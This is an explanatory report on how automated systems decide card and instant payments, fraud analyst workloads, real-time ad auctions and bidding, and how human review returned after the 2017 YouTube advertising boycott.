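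In 2024, Mastercard said a new version of its score had cut false positives by more than 85% and raised fraud detection by 20% on average, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says New AI Model Ups Fraud Detection by 20%*. Both figures come from Mastercard's own analysis, and the detection figure is based on "initial modeling".

False declines are easy to overlook because they leave little evidence. A fraud that gets through usually produces a complaint and a chargeback, but when a bank refuses an honest customer, the purchase never happens and the bank may never find out that it was wrong. Ant International avoided this problem in its first eight weeks because the models scored payments without stopping any. The company could see how the payments turned out, though this meant letting the fraud through as well.

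### When the issuer does not answer

Stand-in processing handles payments that an issuer cannot answer in time, using a default the issuer chose in advance. Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing* calls the practice as old as Visa's network. BASE relied on two lists: a negative file of cards to refuse and a VIP file of customers to treat more generously. Issuers also set fixed limits, and PYMNTS gives the example of $500 for every card in a portfolio. Mastercard lets issuers set daily limits for stand-in approvals but can refuse some or all of these payments if it detects fraud on a range of card numbers.

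When an issuer answers too late, even by a moment, fixed stand-in rules are used instead, and these refuse many good payments. The patent filing on timeouts includes data from one issuer with a 10-second limit. About 0.34% of its payments, or 64,486, took longer than that, and most of those answers arrived around the eleventh second. Stand-in approval rates are about 20% lower than normal, so perhaps 12,000 customers were turned away because of the delay. Waiting two seconds longer would have let the issuer decide many of these payments itself.

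In October 2020 Visa introduced a machine-learning version of stand-in processing. It trained a neural network on billions of ordinary payments, made over six months, to predict whether each issuer would approve or refuse a payment. The model treats an account's past payments as one sequence, so its predictions reflect the customer's habits. Visa says that during one European bank's outage, the approval rate rose by more than 30% for online and other remote purchases and by 20% for purchases in person. Finextra reported Visa's claim that the system could cut refusals by up to half in some cases. Mastercard offers a similar service that uses more than 200 variables.

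Visa's main evidence of accuracy is that the model matches the issuer's decision more than 95% of the time. But a system that approved every payment would match about 93% of the time, because issuers approve 93% of payments on average. A better test is how many of the issuer's refusals the model reproduces, and Visa gives no figure for that. Visa counts 101 million payments a year that arrive during outages. If the model handled all of them and disagreed with the issuer on 5%, it would decide about 5 million payments a year differently than the issuer would have.

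The stand-in model also copies each bank's habits, good or bad. If a bank usually refuses too many honest travelers, the model will learn to refuse them too. With the old rules, an employee could read the default and change it. A bank that switches to the model still chooses its default in advance, but nobody has written it down.

Stripe warns that it may decline a payment but be unable to reach the card network, which then approves the payment on its own. The merchant may still collect the money, even though Stripe has not set it aside.

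## Fraud analysts and payments held for review

When a doubtful payment can wait, a bank can pass it to a fraud analyst, who decides whether it goes through. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works for online shops. Software decides most of the thousands of purchases made each day, and analysts review perhaps 5%, those where the model's predictions are least certain.

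### What an analyst does with an alert

Suppose a customer in Brazil sends R$2,000 to a stranger through Pix, the central bank's instant-transfer system, and a model at the customer's bank raises an alert. The analyst can compare the amount with the customer's usual payments and check whether the customer has used that phone before. The bank can also look up the receiving account in a central directory. According to *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), the directory gives the account's age, its number of recent payments and any fraud markers from other banks. If the account opened last week and has already received 60 transfers, the analyst has good reason to suspect fraud. If the case is still unclear, the analyst can phone the customer before releasing or refusing the payment.

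Calling the customer works best when a thief has taken over the account, because the real customer will say they never made the payment. It works less well when a swindler has talked the customer into paying, since the customer may insist that everything is fine. In their simulation of Pix fraud, Zeimarani and colleagues assume that analysts stop 85% of the account takeovers they review but only 55% of these scams.

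Analysts usually see the model's score alongside the other facts, and some probably rely on it heavily. Their verdicts are then less independent of the model than they look. This matters because the bank may train its next model on those verdicts.

### Payments whose outcome nobody learns

A fraud model learns from past payments labeled as fraudulent or legitimate. Some labels come from customers' complaints and others from analysts. Ant Financial, the Chinese payments group, labeled two large datasets by combining automatic rules with manual checks after the fact. Confirmation often took up to a month, according to *Real-time dynamic graph learning with temporal attention for financial fraud detection*. A model that learns only from confirmed cases therefore always lags somewhat behind current fraud.

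Refusals cause a harder problem because the bank usually cannot tell which ones were mistakes, so it has no reliable labels for refused payments. Leitão and colleagues discuss this gap, usually called the selective labels problem.

Suppose analysts refuse 100 payments, of which 40 are fraudulent. If the bank labels all 100 as fraud, the next model will be trained on 60 legitimate payments marked as fraud. If the bank leaves them out, the model learns only from payments that looked safe enough to approve. The bank could approve five of the 100 at random and see which turn out to be fraudulent, but about two of them would be. It could also ask the customers, though this takes time and a thief may answer.

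A bank can sometimes compare analysts without knowing whether the payments they refused were fraudulent. If two analysts each refuse 10% of their cases, and 1% of the first analyst's approvals turn out to be fraudulent compared with 2% of the second's, the first is doing better. But the comparison is fair only if both analysts received similar cases, which won't be true if the bank sends its hardest cases to its best analysts.

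### Dividing cases among a limited team

When a bank has more alerts than its analysts can review, it has to decide which analyst reviews which alerts. A simple method is to send each alert to the analyst most likely to judge it correctly. But if one analyst is best at every kind of alert, this method sends that person all of them, which is more than one person can review.

Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software, has studied the problem with simulated analysts, because real teams rarely produce enough public data. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) created 50 of them for *FiFAR*. Each is a formula that produces a decision on a bank account application, with a chance of error that depends on the application's details. Some depend heavily on the model's score, some use only a few facts, and some are more likely to wrongly refuse older applicants. The million applications are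 also synthetic, but Feedzai's researchers generated them from anonymized real ones. Feedzai (2025) later released the dataset with tools for creating more simulated analysts.

The tests divided the applications into batches of 250 or 5,000 and set a quota for each analyst in each batch. People could decide at most 20% or 50% of a batch, and in some tests half the team was absent. Lower scores were better, and one missed fraud counted as much as about 19 wrongly refused applicants. Software alone scored 918. When the software refused the riskiest 5% and sent the next cases to analysts at random, the score fell to between 746 and 768. Two methods that tried to match each case to the right analyst did slightly worse with the mixed team, at 765 to 790, probably because the training data contained too few frauds to estimate each analyst's skill well. One of these methods did better than random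 assignment when all the analysts were easier to predict.

Feedzai's next method, DeCCaF, worked better. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. One model estimates how likely each application is to be fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. The second model needs only one analyst's verdict per past case, which is all that most banks have. A solver then assigns the whole batch at once to maximize the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding any analyst's quota. Both models give more weight to the more serious kind of mistake.

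A made-up example shows why it helps to assign a batch together. Ana and Ben can take one case each:

| | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's chance of being right | 95% | 90% |
| Ben's chance of being right | 90% | 60% |

If the easy case arrives first and goes to Ana, the better analyst, Ben is left with the hard one. The expected number of correct decisions is then 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. Swapping the cases raises it to 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80, even though Ana no longer takes the case she is more likely to get right.

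Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on teams of nine simulated analysts. The software handled about a tenth of the alerts, as did each analyst, and there were roughly 2,900 past verdicts per analyst to learn from. In one typical setting, the weighted total of mistakes per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counted as 1, was 4.79 if the bank refused every flagged payment, 4.58 if software decided every case, and 4.0 if cases were assigned at random. An earlier matching method lowered it to 3.63 and DeCCaF to 3.4. Across six settings, DeCCaF reduced the total by 8.4% on average. It clearly beat the earlier method in five settings, and there was no clear difference in the sixth.

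These gains depend on how the researchers built the simulated analysts. They made each one better, on average, than refusing every alert, so human review was bound to look useful. In the same setting, the analysts caught about 83% of the fraud they saw but refused 28% of honest applicants. *PixSim* assumes that analysts wrongly refuse only 3% of legitimate payments, and neither refusal rate comes from observing real analysts.

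The solver also takes time. Alves and colleagues found no significant improvement from running it for more than 60 seconds, but even a few seconds would be too long for a card payment. A bank can use this kind of assignment for account applications, or for payments it is allowed to hold.

Assigning cases by software can also lead managers to judge analysts unfairly. If the software sends the hardest cases to the best analysts, their error rates rise and a manager may conclude that they have become careless. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases and judging them on those.

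### How much checking justifies automation

Random checks can also help a bank decide which cases no longer need an analyst. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) holds that a bank needs more than a good fraud score before it lets software act alone. It also needs recent evidence that the software makes few enough mistakes on that type of case.

Under Deng's method, the bank sets a limit on mistakes, for example that no more than 2% of automatically approved payments may be fraudulent. People audit a random sample, including payments that software would otherwise decide alone. From the audits whose outcomes are known, the bank calculates the highest error rate that is still plausible. It then adds an allowance for change since the audits, because thieves may have found a new trick. The software may act alone only if

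*U* + *L* × *age* ≤ *α*

where *U* is the highest plausible error rate, *L* is the most the rate could have risen per day, *age* is the average age of the audits in days, and *α* is the limit. Otherwise the cases stay with the analysts.

The bank has to choose *L* itself. Deng proves that a bank cannot guarantee anything about today's payments from old outcomes and current scores without assuming something about how fast fraud changes. Even if two banks had identical records up to this morning, every payment approved today could be honest at one bank and fraudulent at the other.

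The number of audits grows quickly as the limit tightens. If none of the audited cases is a mistake, the smallest sufficient number is

*n* = ln *δ* / ln(1 − (*α* − *ρ*))

rounded up, where *ρ* is the allowance for change and *δ* is the accepted chance of wrongly authorizing automation. With *δ* at 5%, no allowance for change and a 2% limit, the bank needs 149 clean audits. If old evidence uses up half the limit, it needs 299. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. Deng's own tests are stricter, since they check many score thresholds again and again and each check is another chance to be wrong.

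Deng tried the method on three sets of historical transactions, assuming no change in fraud over time:

| Transactions | Limit on fraud among automatic approvals | Decided automatically | Reviewed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online purchases | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| European card payments | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Bitcoin transfers | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns add up to more than 100% because people also audit some of the automatic decisions. On one day in the online purchase data, the method drew on 6,643 past audits, of which 85 had found fraud. The highest plausible fraud rate was 1.906%, just under the limit. Software approved 2,777 purchases, and analysts received 490, plus 308 audits. Of the automatic approvals, 41 (1.48%) were fraudulent.

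Auditing more cases can reduce the share that people have to review. For online purchases, people reviewed 27.0% of cases when the audit rate was 5% and 23.2% when it was 10%, because the extra evidence let software take over more decisions. At an audit rate of 30%, the audits themselves raised the share to 37.6%.

The results depend heavily on the bank's choices. If the bank allows for a daily rise of 0.05 percentage points in the fraud rate among approved online purchases, automation drops from 84.4% to 5.4%. With a 0.1% limit, automation drops to zero. But about 3.7% of the purchases in that test were fraudulent, far more than in ordinary card payments.

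Automatic refusals were even harder to justify. Deng required that no more than 5% of refused transactions be legitimate, and only the Bitcoin data met that standard. At the European bank that Mestre and colleagues describe, 29% of flagged payments were legitimate, so refusing them all would far exceed Deng's limit.

Deng simulated the audits and the delay before their results arrived, using data in which every outcome was known. A real bank would not know the outcome of a payment it had refused, so to audit one it would have to contact the customer or let the payment go through.

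### Half an hour to decide

Brazil's central bank has given fraud analysts more time than a card payment allows. Its instant payment system, Pix, handled about 5.9 billion transfers a month in 2025. A transfer is final within seconds, and the sender's bank cannot reverse it. A victim can ask for the money back, but the receiving bank can return only what is still in the account. Zeimarani and colleagues describe a case in which thieves took money from five victims and started moving it on within two to four minutes. The thieves moved R$863,000 through four layers of accounts in less than five hours. In 2025, banks returned only 9% of the disputed money in cases they accepted as fraud. That share rose to 14.2% between February and April 2026, after new rules made reporting and blocking faster.

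Stopping the money before it leaves is much more effective than recovering it afterwards. Brazilian banks may hold a suspicious Pix transfer for 30 minutes during the day or 60 minutes at night, Jornal do Tocantins reported when the central bank announced new Pix limits. The central bank requires banks to notify the customer when they need the extra time. A central bank director quoted by CriptoFácil said the customer's bank might contact the customer during the hold, and would refuse the payment if it still strongly suspected fraud.

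According to Zeimarani and colleagues, a transfer settles by default if nobody decides on it before the time runs out. A long queue can therefore have the same effect as approving the payment, after a half-hour wait for the customer.

*PixSim* estimates how often held payments might expire before an analyst reviews them. It simulates about a million accounts, the thieves who use some of them, and a team of analysts who take alerts in the order they arrive. A typical review takes six minutes, but some take much longer, so the average is about seven. At that rate, six analysts can clear roughly 25 cases in 30 minutes. If 40 cases are already waiting on a busy afternoon, the next one will probably expire before anyone opens it.

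The table shows the simulated results for a rule that refuses the riskiest transfers outright and sends the next riskiest to analysts:

| Team | Alerts that expired | Stolen money lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| Six analysts, with shifts matched to when alerts arrive | 2% | 12% |
| Same total hours, spread evenly over the day | 52% | 27% |
| Three analysts, with shifts matched to when alerts arrive | 77% | 32% |
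| No fraud checks before payment | none raised | 79% |

When shifts are spread evenly, analysts sit idle in the early morning and fall behind when most people are making payments. Changing the shifts cut the share of alerts that expired from 52% to 2% without adding working hours or improving the model.

Another rule in the simulation sends fewer cases to analysts when the queue is long. With three analysts, 12% of its alerts expired, compared with 77% under the fixed rule, but the total loss was about the same. With six analysts, the fixed rule was clearly better, losing 12% of the money compared with 22% under the other rule, because it refused the riskiest transfers without using any of the analysts' time.

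Zeimarani and colleagues adjusted four parts of the simulation to match the central bank's figures for 2025. The full simulation then recovered 9.6% of disputed money, close to the real 9.0%. It was less accurate for February to April 2026, recovering 11.4% when the real figure was 14.2%. These comparisons test how money moves and returns after a fraud, but they are weak evidence about whether the simulated analysts are realistic, since the analysts' speed and accuracy are assumptions. The simulation also applies the same rule at every bank in Brazil, and its fraud scores may be better than real ones. The exact losses are therefore doubtful, but the scheduling problem should appear wherever alerts come in waves and held payments expire.

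Holds also inconvenience honest customers. Over 20 simulated days, the fixed rule with six analysts refused about 404 legitimate transfers. Analysts refused 361 of them and the automatic rule refused 43. The analysts received the less certain cases, so this difference does not mean that people judge worse than software.

### Four days in Britain, ten seconds in the EU

British banks normally have until the end of the next business day to complete a transfer, although most transfers arrive much sooner. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let a bank delay a suspicious sterling transfer within the UK until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and it must need the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police.

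Four business days gives the bank time to reach a customer who is at work or asleep, and perhaps to persuade one who still trusts the swindler, but a delay that long can also make a house purchase fall through. The bank must normally tell the customer that the payment is delayed, why, and what information it needs, and it must cover any interest or charges the delay causes. British banks also have to reimburse many scam victims, which gives them a financial reason to use their power to delay payments.

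The EU's Instant Payments Regulation, adopted in 2024, instead requires an instant transfer in euros to reach the recipient's account within 10 seconds of the order, at any hour of any day. Banks in the euro area that offer ordinary euro transfers have had to let customers send instant ones since 9 October 2025. The regulation gives no extra time for a suspicious payment, so a bank with doubts has to refuse it or let it through. The 20-second review assumed at the start would take twice the time allowed.

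EU lawmakers partly solved this problem by moving checks outside the 10 seconds. Before the customer confirms a transfer, the bank must check whether the recipient's name matches the account number and warn the customer if it does not. The 10 seconds have not started at that point, so the customer can take as long as they like to decide. Banks also check their customers against EU sanctions lists at least once a day, instead of during each instant transfer.

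## How an ad auction runs while a page loads

Advertisers used to approve where their ads would appear, but not each showing of an ad. A car maker's ad buyer might negotiate with a newspaper's sales staff for 500,000 views on the website's motoring pages in May, at a price of $10 per thousand, and they would put the terms in a written order. The buyer could look at the pages before agreeing to spend the $5,000, and that one decision covered all the views.

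Real-time bidding sells each view separately, to whichever advertiser will pay most for that viewer at that moment.

### One auction, step by step

Exchanges are companies that run ad auctions, and bidders are companies that bid in them on behalf of advertisers. Most exchanges and bidders communicate in a common format called OpenRTB. IAB Tech Lab's *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5* (2016) includes a sample request for a video ad. In this example, someone opens a page with "Car Show", an episode of the series "All About Cars". As the page loads, code in it asks an exchange for an ad, and the exchange sends a bid request to many bidders.

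The sample request describes the site, the program, the viewer's device and the size of the video player. It places the viewer in two groups, "auto intenders" (presumably people likely to buy a car) and "auto enthusiasts". The ad must last between 5 and 30 seconds, and the lowest acceptable price is 3 cents per thousand views. The tmax field gives bidders 120 milliseconds to answer, including the time messages take to travel over the internet.

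Each bidder's software checks the request against its customers' targeting rules and their limits on how often one person may see an ad. According to PPC Land, it then estimates what the view is worth and chooses an ad before returning a price or declining. The exchange picks a winner, usually the highest bid that meets the publisher's conditions, and sends that bidder a win notice. The viewer's browser then loads and displays the ad. A separate billing notice confirms that the bidder owes money, because an ad can win the auction but never appear, for instance if the viewer has already closed the page.

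Like Google, the exchange described in CloudX's *OpenRTB Overview* discards late bids. The late bidder loses a chance to buy one ad view, probably worth a cent or less, and another advertiser usually fills the space. Much less is lost than when a card payment times out at a till.

Google's *Testing and Releasing Your Application* explains that Google measures the time from when it sends a request until it receives the reply, so travel time counts toward the deadline. A signal in optical fiber needs about 40 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, half of Google's shortest limit. A company that wants to bid on views from both coasts therefore usually needs servers on both.

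Ad companies and publishers choose the rest of the deadline. CloudX allows 1,400 milliseconds by default, almost 12 times the limit in the standard's sample request. Prebid, which provides free bid-collecting software, lets the publisher set the limit for the whole auction. Bids arrive too late to count if the limit is too short, and viewers leave before the ad appears if it is too long. Prebid suggests giving its server 50% to 75% of the total, so a publisher that allows one second would give the server 500 to 750 milliseconds to collect bids.

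Digital billboards have no page to load. A later version of the IAB Tech Lab standard includes a field for the time a billboard is due to show the ad. An exchange could therefore hold the auction well before then, and a person could in principle check the ad and its location together.

### How much to bid

Suppose a customer action, such as a sale, is worth *v* to the advertiser, and a model predicts that showing the ad will cause one with probability *p*. The view is then worth

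*V* = *v* × *p*

If a shoe retailer makes $40 on a sale and one ad view in 5,000 causes a sale, a view is worth 0.8 cents, or $8 per thousand. This calculation counts only sales that the ad caused. A model that only predicts who will buy gives high values to people who were about to buy the shoes anyway, so the retailer pays to reach customers it already had.

The best bid depends on the type of auction. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays roughly what the runner-up bid. The retailer should bid its full $8, because the bid determines whether it wins but not how much it pays. If the next-highest bid is $5, the retailer pays about $5 and gains $3. If it had bid $4.50 to save money, it would have lost a view it could have bought at a profit.

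In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. A retailer that bids $8 for something worth $8 gains nothing when it wins. It has to bid less, which the industry calls bid shading, and accept that it will lose more often. If *W*(*b*) is the chance that a bid of *b* wins, the best bid is the one that maximizes

(*V* − *b*) × *W*(*b*)

The table below shows hypothetical chances of winning, estimated from the retailer's past bids. The last two columns give the retailer's expected gain from entering a thousand auctions.

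| Bid per thousand views | Chance of winning | Gain if views are worth $8 | Gain if valued at $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 20% | $1.00 | $0.60 |
| $4 | 40% | $1.60 | $0.80 |
| $5 | 55% | $1.65 | $0.55 |
| $6 | 65% | $1.30 | $0.00 |
| $8 | 80% | $0.00 | −$1.60 |

Of these bids, $5 is best for a retailer with plenty of money. The $6 column applies to a retailer with a limited budget. If a million suitable auctions were spread evenly over the day, a retailer with $1,600 to spend that bid $5 would win 55% of them until it ran out of money around 2 p.m., after buying 320,000 views. Pacing software prevents this by multiplying the value of every view by a fraction, here three-quarters, which lowers it from $8 to $6. The best bid is then $4. The retailer wins 400,000 views over the whole day for the same $1,600 and can expect 80 sales instead of 64. The software lowers the fraction when spending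 runs ahead of schedule and raises it when spending falls behind.

Exchanges switched quickly from second-price to first-price auctions, according to *Bid Shading in The Brave New World of First-Price Auctions* (2020). Many advertisers had trouble calculating bids for the new auctions, so Google and other exchanges began offering to shade, or lower, bids for them. This creates a slight conflict of interest, because exchanges also work for publishers, who want higher prices.

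Bidders can do the calculation themselves. In *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization*, Pan, Kitts and colleagues (2020) use a formula that predicts the profit from each possible bid and is simple enough to maximize during the auction. Working at Verizon Media, which ran its own bidding system, they found that shading cut the price per view to about 55% of the unshaded cost. Their method earned advertisers 7% more profit than bidding the most likely winning price, and 4.3% more than an exchange's shading service.

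The retailer's staff supply only a few of the numbers in this calculation: the value of a sale, the budget and the maximum bid. Software estimates the probabilities and chooses the price of each bid. If the staff enter the value of a sale as $80 instead of $40, the software will overbid in every auction, and no single bid will look strange enough for anyone to notice the mistake.

### What people decide in advance

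Advertisers also choose their audience, their ads, and the sites where the ads may or may not run. Publishers set minimum prices and standing blocks on certain advertisers or whole categories of advertising. One sample request in the standard, for a weather app, bars three advertisers and five categories. When six companies started OpenRTB in November 2010, their first goal was a common format for exchanging block lists. They released it a month later, before any format for bids.

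In a private deal, a publisher and an advertiser still negotiate terms beforehand, and the exchange applies them to each view that qualifies. In the standard's example, one agency has a minimum price of $2.50 per thousand views and another has a minimum of $2. The advertiser knows which publisher it is buying from, but software decides which views to buy.

The ad itself does need approval before it can enter an auction. Google requires a review of every ad, and automatic systems do at least some of the reviewing. Google filters out bids that offer a rejected ad, and it deactivates an approved ad after 15 days without use. On Xandr, another exchange, a review typically takes 24 hours, according to FreeWheel, whose ad-buying system submits ads to both companies. Exchanges can take this long, compared with the 120 milliseconds in the sample bid request, because one review may cover millions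 of views.

Reviewing an ad is useful only if the ad stays the same afterwards. In *Creative Approve Status*, Hui and Yang (2025) discuss an ad whose status had changed from approved back to pending. Yang, a developer, suspected the cause was placeholders in the ad that software fills in later. Hui, of Google's support team, confirmed only that an ad needs approval before it can enter auctions.

Exchanges also limit prices. Google rejects any bid above $5,000 per thousand views, or $5 for a single view, to protect itself and its partners from software bugs and wrong settings. The limit would stop a bidder that entered $8,000 instead of $8, but not one that entered $800. The advertiser's own maximum bid has to catch smaller mistakes like that.

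Staff keep revising these settings while a campaign runs. The 2,020 marketers in a survey covering 25 countries reported spending almost ten hours a week adjusting campaigns by hand (Rijo, 2026, *Marketers still spend 10 hours a week on manual optimization, DV finds*). That was only 14 minutes less than a year earlier, although the share using outside AI bidding tools had risen from 42% to 50%. DoubleVerify, which ran the survey, sells tools for measuring and optimizing ads.

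### The match that nobody sees

Nobody checks which ad will appear on which page for which viewer before it is shown. An airline may have approved its ad, its audience and a respected newspaper's website. If the newspaper then publishes a story about a plane crash, the ad can appear beside it even though nobody made a mistake in those approvals. Worse combinations led to an advertising boycott in 2017.

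Advertisers can reduce this risk by limiting where their ads run. An exclusion list names the sites to avoid, so a new site is allowed until someone adds it. An inclusion list names the only sites where the ads may appear, so someone has to approve a new site first. Inclusion lists are closer to the old practice, but few advertisers in a 2023 study used them. Digital Content Next reported that advertisers in the study had put 4,500 "made-for-advertising" sites, which exist mainly to display ads, on exclusion lists.

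The average campaign in that study ran on 44,000 websites and apps, with a range of 3,627 to 222,534, according to Reed Smith, a law firm that contributed to the study. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), the US trade body that carried it out, thought fewer than 5,000 sites would probably be enough. ANA executive Bill Duggan, quoted by AdExchanger, doubted that a marketer could name even 44 sites they would want to advertise on.

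An advertiser can check sites before the campaign starts, so latency is not the obstacle. At two minutes per site, one person would need about 37 working weeks to check 44,000 sites and about four to check 5,000. To shorten the work further, ANA (2023) recommended choosing 75 to 100 trusted sellers, who could provide access to thousands of good sites. But even a careful check of a news site cannot cover articles written later.

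### Where the money goes

The ANA's 2023 study also traced how advertisers' money was spent. It covered 21 advertisers, $123 million of spending and 35.5 billion ad views on the open web. For each dollar that entered a buying platform, the study found that 29 cents went to transaction costs, mainly platform fees. Another 35 cents bought views that were fraudulent, impossible to measure, on made-for-advertising sites or not visible on the screen. The remaining 36 cents bought views that met the study's standards.

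Only about half of the 67 advertisers who first joined had contracts giving them direct rights to the buying platform's data. The 21 in the final sample may therefore have watched their spending more closely than most, and the average advertiser may have done worse.

The ANA now publishes quarterly figures. Its *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) for January to March 2026 covers 66 advertisers, $160 million and 20.9 billion views. It matches buying platforms' records of individual views with records from companies that check whether ads were visible and free of fraud. The next quarter's figures come from the *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) by Fiducia, which supplies the project's technology.

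| Share of spending | 2023 study | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction costs | 29% | 25.9% | 27.2% |
| Views that failed the standards | 35% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Views that met the standards | 36% | 43.3% | 45.1% |

The rise from 36% to 45.1% is hard to interpret because the newer figures also include apps and internet-connected television, which made up 41.6% of spending in the latest quarter. ANA (2026) found that the measured visibility of identical television ad space could range from 0% to 100%, depending on the measuring equipment and software. Some views counted as failed may therefore have reached people. The quarterly figures also leave out agency fees, so an advertiser's full budget buys fewer good views than the table suggests.

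Made-for-advertising sites took about 15% of spending in the 2023 study and 1.1% in early 2026. The samples differ, but a drop this large suggests that advertisers can mostly avoid a known type of bad site without inspecting individual views.

The quarterly reports also compare the better-performing half of advertisers with the rest. In early 2026 the better half used about 33,000 sites and apps, and the other half about 67,000. This fits the case for shorter lists but doesn't prove they caused the better results. The ANA also argued that buying better views lowers prices, citing the $5.45 per thousand views that the better half paid and the $7.40 that the other half paid. A quarter later the better half paid more, at $7.90 compared with $6.55. Counting only views that met the standards, the better half still paid less, at $11.94 per thousand compared with $13.80.

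## The 2017 advertising boycott and the return of human reviewers

On 9 February 2017, The Times of London (2017) reported that an ad for the Mercedes E-Class had appeared on a YouTube video that showed the Isis flag and praised jihad. The newspaper found hundreds of Western brands advertising on extremist or inflammatory content, many of them unknowingly. An ad for Marie Curie, a hospice charity, ran on a video promoting the neo-Nazi group Combat 18, and advertising for the supermarket Waitrose appeared on the website of Britain First, a far-right party.

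Software had placed these ads without anyone choosing the sites or videos. It followed people around the web, so someone who visited the Mercedes website in February might see a Mercedes ad on a hate site in April. YouTube users needed Google's approval to earn ad money, and approval took a few days to a few weeks, but Google had apparently approved supporters of extremism. Ad agencies kept exclusion lists, but the lists missed these sites and videos.

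Blocking a site did not always keep an advertiser's ads off it. Mixbook, which sells photo books, had blocked the right-wing news site Breitbart but found its ads there anyway, Fortune (2017) reported. Disqus, the company that ran Breitbart's comment section, was selling ads on the site through Disqus's own web addresses.

*Brands accused of funding terror groups through online ads* (Oakes, 2017) describes a pro-Isis video that carried a Mercedes ad and had more than 115,000 views. At the article's rate of $7.60 per thousand views, the video would have earned only about $870, even if every view carried an ad. Advertisers had more reason to worry about their reputations. *Will humans make a comeback in the wake of the YouTube boycott?* (Glaser, 2017) reports a poll of 502 YouTube viewers in which 36% took an ad as an endorsement of the video, though about half said the ad did not change their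 opinion of the brand.

Fortune (2016) described US presidential campaign ads appearing next to videos promoting illegal activities. Advertisers began to leave Google in March 2017. The Guardian withdrew on 16 March after its own ads appeared next to extremist material, and the BBC, Channel 4 and the British government soon followed, according to *Google Scrambles After British Government, Media Outlets Pull Ads* (Ingram, 2017). Five days later, more than 250 companies had left, Alexi Mostrous reported for The Times in *Global brands shun Google over row over extremist content* (2017). They included Volkswagen, Toyota, Tesco and McDonald's.

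Large American companies joined the boycott within days, but some pulled only some of their ads. General Motors kept advertising on YouTube's home page, and Walmart and Johnson & Johnson kept buying ads on its premium channels, according to MarTech's *Timeline*.

### Google's replies

Ronan Harris, the head of Google UK, replied on 17 March in *Improving our brand safety controls* (2017). He wrote that people uploaded 400 hours of video to YouTube every minute, admitted that Google did not always get it right, and promised advertisers more control.

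On 20 March Matt Brittin, Google's head in Europe, apologized at a conference in London. He also said Google did not plan to employ anyone to search for extremist videos, and that staff would examine only those that users or software had flagged. They reviewed 98% of flagged content within 24 hours, he said. But The Times had flagged six virulently antisemitic videos the week before, and Google removed none of them within 24 hours, according to Mostrous.

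The next day, Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler (2017), apologized again in *Expanded safeguards for advertisers* and promised to hire "significant numbers of people" to review questionable content. Advertisers would be able to exclude a site or channel from all their campaigns at once, and Google would soon resolve complaints about misplaced ads within hours. Google also changed its default settings to exclude potentially objectionable content unless an advertiser opted in. The new defaults probably protected more advertisers than the new controls did, because they also covered those who never changed their settings.

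In April YouTube began requiring a channel to have 10,000 views and pass a review before it could carry ads. Late in the year advertisers boycotted the site again, over ads beside videos of "scantily clad children" (Axios, *Google plans to have 10,000 human content reviewers in 2018*, 2017). YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, then set a goal of having more than 10,000 people across Google working on content that might break its rules (*Expanding our work against abuse of our platform*). That total included existing staff, though some publications reported it as 10,000 new jobs (Streaming Media, *YouTube Will Grow Video Moderation Team to Over 10,000 in 2018*).

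In January 2018 Google (2018) raised the entry requirement to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. It also promised to have people review every channel in Google Preferred, its package of popular channels for advertisers, and to run ads there only on videos that had passed a check.

### What the reviewers reviewed

None of these people approved individual ad views. They judged things that software would then use many times:

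| What a person examined | When | What software still did alone |
|---|---|---|
| Videos used to train software | Before training | Flagged similar videos |
| A channel applying to carry ads | Before it could earn money | Placed ads on its later videos |
| A video in Google Preferred | Before ads ran on it | Matched ads to viewers |
| A website for an inclusion list | Before ads could run there | Bought views on its pages |
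| A misplaced ad | After someone saw it | Placed the next ad |

Between June and December 2017, staff reviewed nearly 2 million videos for violent extremism, and Google used their verdicts to train software to recognize such videos. Wojcicki wrote that software flagged 98% of the videos YouTube removed for violent extremism. That figure excludes extremist videos that neither software nor users noticed.

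Users uploaded 400 hours of video a minute, or 576,000 hours a day. Having people watch every video once at normal speed before it carried an ad would have taken about 100,000 full-time employees. At $20 an hour, that would have cost about $4.2 billion a year, or nearly 5% of the roughly $90 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in during 2016.

Human review was fast enough, since a video can wait a day for its first ad. Google could also cut the cost of review by checking only the videos that earned the most, roughly as it did with Google Preferred.

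### JPMorgan Chase's list

JPMorgan Chase checked its ad placements itself after one of its ads appeared on a site called "Hillary 4 Prison". Its ads were running on about 400,000 websites. Only 12,000 of those had produced any clicks, according to Business Insider. Glaser reports that an intern opened those 12,000 sites over 30 days and flagged about 7,000 placements as unsuitable. The bank cut its list to 5,000 sites and made a separate list of 1,000 YouTube channels that people had checked.

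If the intern worked 21 eight-hour days, they had about 50 seconds per site. That is enough time to reject a site named "Hillary 4 Prison", but probably not to learn much about one that looks respectable.

The bank reported that its ads performed about as well as before. It saw little change in the price of ad views or in how visible the ads were, according to MediaPost's *JPMorgan Chase Limits Ads*. However, the bank's marketing chief, Kristin Lemkau, said "It's only been a few days", quoted in AdExchanger's *JPMorgan Chase Takes Brand Safety Into Its Own Hands* (2017). A drop in new accounts could be hard to detect that soon.

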